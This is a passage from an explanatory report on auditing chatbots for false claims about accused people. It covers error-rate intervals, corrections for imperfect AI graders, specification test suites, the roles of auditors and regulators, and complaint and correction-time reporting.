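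Suppose the auditor finds 6 errors in 300 answers, a rate of 2%. Another 300 questions of the same kind might produce 3 errors or 10, so the result needs an interval. The formula in most introductory textbooks gives 0.4% to 3.6%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that this formula fails on small test sets and for rates near 0% or 100%, and recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an alternative designed for proportions. The Wilson interval here is about 0.9% to 4.3%.

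The textbook formula fails when an audit finds no errors, because its interval then runs from 0% to 0%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule for complications they have never seen. After *n* operations without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 300 error-free answers, that is 1%, because a model with a true error rate of 1% would produce 300 such answers in a row about 5% of the time (0.99^300).

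An error rate of 1% is high for a product with many users. If people ask a chatbot about criminal cases a million times a month, it would give 10,000 false or misleading answers each month. To lower the upper limit on the error rate to 0.1%, an auditor would have to check about 3,000 answers and find no errors.

Results for smaller groups need the same care. If the 300 answers are spread evenly over nine legal stages, each stage has about 33, so even if the audit finds no errors in the answers about acquittals, the true error rate for that stage could still be as high as about 9%.

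Matched versions of one case also give less information than separate cases. If 300 answers come from 50 cases in six versions each, and errors within a case have a correlation of 0.3, they give only as much information as about 120 independent answers. If the audit finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is therefore 2.5% rather than 1%. Writing more cases is usually better than writing more versions of each.

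### Correcting for an imperfect grader

People cannot read every answer in a large audit, so a model usually does most of the grading. Its mistakes distort the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. It needs the grader's sensitivity, the share of real errors that it flags, and its specificity, the share of sound answers that it clears:

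true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 5% of answers, catches 90% of errors and clears 97% of sound answers. The true error rate is then (0.05 − 0.03) / 0.87, or about 2.3%, which is less than half the flagged rate. In 1,000 answers, the grader flags 50, of which about 21 are real errors and 29 are sound answers. It misses about 2 errors.

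These figures are realistic for a good grader on a simple task. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Deciding whether an answer prejudges a suspect may well be harder.

The auditor estimates the two rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also graded. If this set is small, the result can be very imprecise. With 1,000 test answers and a calibration set of 100 faulty and 100 sound answers, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate of 0% to about 5.8%. If people label 1,000 sound answers instead of 100, the interval narrows to roughly 0.4% to 4.4%. When errors are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms, so people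 should spend most of their labeling effort on sound answers.

The correction is also less reliable with weak graders. Its divisor, 0.87 in the example, approaches zero as a grader gets closer to guessing, which magnifies any calibration error. Sheth and colleagues report that the sensitivity and specificity of their method average 64.7% in Amharic, which makes the divisor about 0.29. A small error in the false alarm rate would then move the corrected result three times as far as in the example. In Burmese, their checklist did worse than asking the model directly for a verdict. An audit in a new language therefore needs its own human-graded sample.

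Comparing two models is riskier still. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one calibration for both can reverse the result. Suppose both models have a true error rate of 2.3%, but the second writes longer answers and the grader clears only 95% of its sound ones. The grader would flag about 7% of the second model's answers, and the first model's calibration would turn that into an estimated error rate of 4.5%, about twice the true rate. In Fiedler's tests on biology questions, one grader was barely better than chance on one model's answers and clearly better on the other's. Each model should have its own calibration sample, at least until the auditor has shown that the grader makes each kind of error equally often on both.

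### Testing models against published specifications

Two projects have tested models against their developers' documents. One, *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), examined 16 models from six developers. A model wrote 20 test prompts for each statement in a specification, and other models judged whether the answers complied. The researchers argue that a developer's models should at least satisfy its own rules when its own model is the judge. By that standard, Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

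These scores are not a ranking of the three companies, because each had different rules to follow. The researchers tested Google's models against rules written in 2022 for a system called Sparrow, and Chan doubts that these rules still apply to Google's models. All the models tested are also several generations old.

In one of the failures, a rule about preventing imminent harm told models to give only generic advice and a disclaimer. The judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, even though a bystander might prevent a death by performing it. A grader could misread a rule about accused people in the same way. If the rule requires an accuser's name beside every allegation, a literal grader would fail a model that helped a woman write "he did this" in her own police statement. Audits should therefore include test cases in which the right answer looks like a violation.

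OpenAI published its own test suite in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec, each with a short note on what compliance means in that situation. To check the notes, people labelled sample answers as compliant or not, and the researchers compared those labels with a grader's verdicts based on the notes. When the two differed, someone checked whether the note, the grader's reading of it or the human label was wrong. GPT-5 Thinking then scored each model's answer five times from 1 to 7, and only a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

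Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they aren't weighted by importance or by how often users encounter each situation. The prompts are simple everyday requests without tricks, and they don't cover agents, which OpenAI tests separately.

The suite has fewer than three prompts per clause on average. If a clause about accused people had three prompts and a model passed them all, the model's true failure rate on that clause could still be as high as 63%. The suite can show that a model does poorly on a whole section of the specification, but a developer would need a separate audit of several hundred cases to learn how its model treats suspects.

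### Who should audit

Developers are in the best position to find errors. They can test a model before release, sample real conversations afterwards and change the training when something goes wrong. Real conversations are valuable because users ask questions that no auditor would think of, but grading them takes more human work. If only 0.2% of real answers contain an error, about 94% of the flags from the grader in the earlier example would be false alarms, so people would have to read the flagged answers before acting on them.

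Developers also decide what to publish. Chan proposes that they report results for every behaviour in their specifications or explain why they have not tested it. He also proposes that they describe serious violations and what they changed afterwards. He acknowledges that pressure to show good results could lead developers to write vaguer rules or drop the difficult ones. For example, a developer could score very well on a vague rule like "treat accused people fairly" because almost any answer satisfies it.

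Outside researchers have less reason to be lenient than developers do. They can keep their test cases secret, which stops a developer from training on them, and they can ask several companies' models the same questions. But they see only the public product, which may change during the test, and they cannot find out how many users received a false answer. Their results are most useful when they publish the questions they no longer need, so others can check the grading.

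Regulators can demand records and order changes, but so far they have been slow. Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint was still pending after about twenty months. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to send their specifications to the EU's AI Office. Chan reads the duty to document adherence to those specifications as covering only behaviour linked to systemic risks, and a false claim that one man is an arsonist would probably not qualify. In the United States, an executive order requires models bought by the federal government to answer factual questions truthfully, which could give agencies grounds to ask for test results. Neither measure was written to protect accused people. Data protection authorities are better placed to act because they enforce a duty of accuracy towards individuals.

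In the most practical arrangement, developers would run the full audit before each major release and publish the result for each of the six measures separately. Outside researchers would repeat part of the audit with secret cases, and regulators would inspect the records that only the developer holds, most importantly the complaints.

### Complaints and correction times

A test set covers only the errors that its author thought of. Complaints can reveal others, because they come from people such as Ashley MacIsaac, whom no auditor would have thought to include. Each complaint should lead to an invented case with the same structure, so that the next audit checks for the error without using the person's name.

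Auditors cannot calculate a model's error rate from a complaint log, because many people never learn that the model made an error about them, and those who complain are more likely to be well known, have a lawyer or speak the developer's language. A fall in complaints may mean that the model has improved or that the complaint form has become harder to find. The log should also record how many complaints the developer upheld and how many accurate statements the developer removed by mistake.

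Correction times measure how long a false accusation lasts after the developer knows about it, which no test before release can measure. Timing should start when the complaint arrives at any of the company's addresses. In the Munich case, timing from Google's online form would have missed the lawyers' first message. Timing should stop only when the false statement no longer appears in answers to differently worded questions, in every language where it had appeared. Another check a month later would catch errors that return, as the ones about Bernklau did within days.

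Developers should include unresolved complaints in these figures. If a company receives ten complaints, corrects six after 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9 days, and still has four open after two months, the median is 4.5 days for the corrected cases but 8 days for all ten. Readers can't tell from either median that the chatbot may still be calling four people criminals, so the company should also publish the number of open complaints and the age of the oldest.
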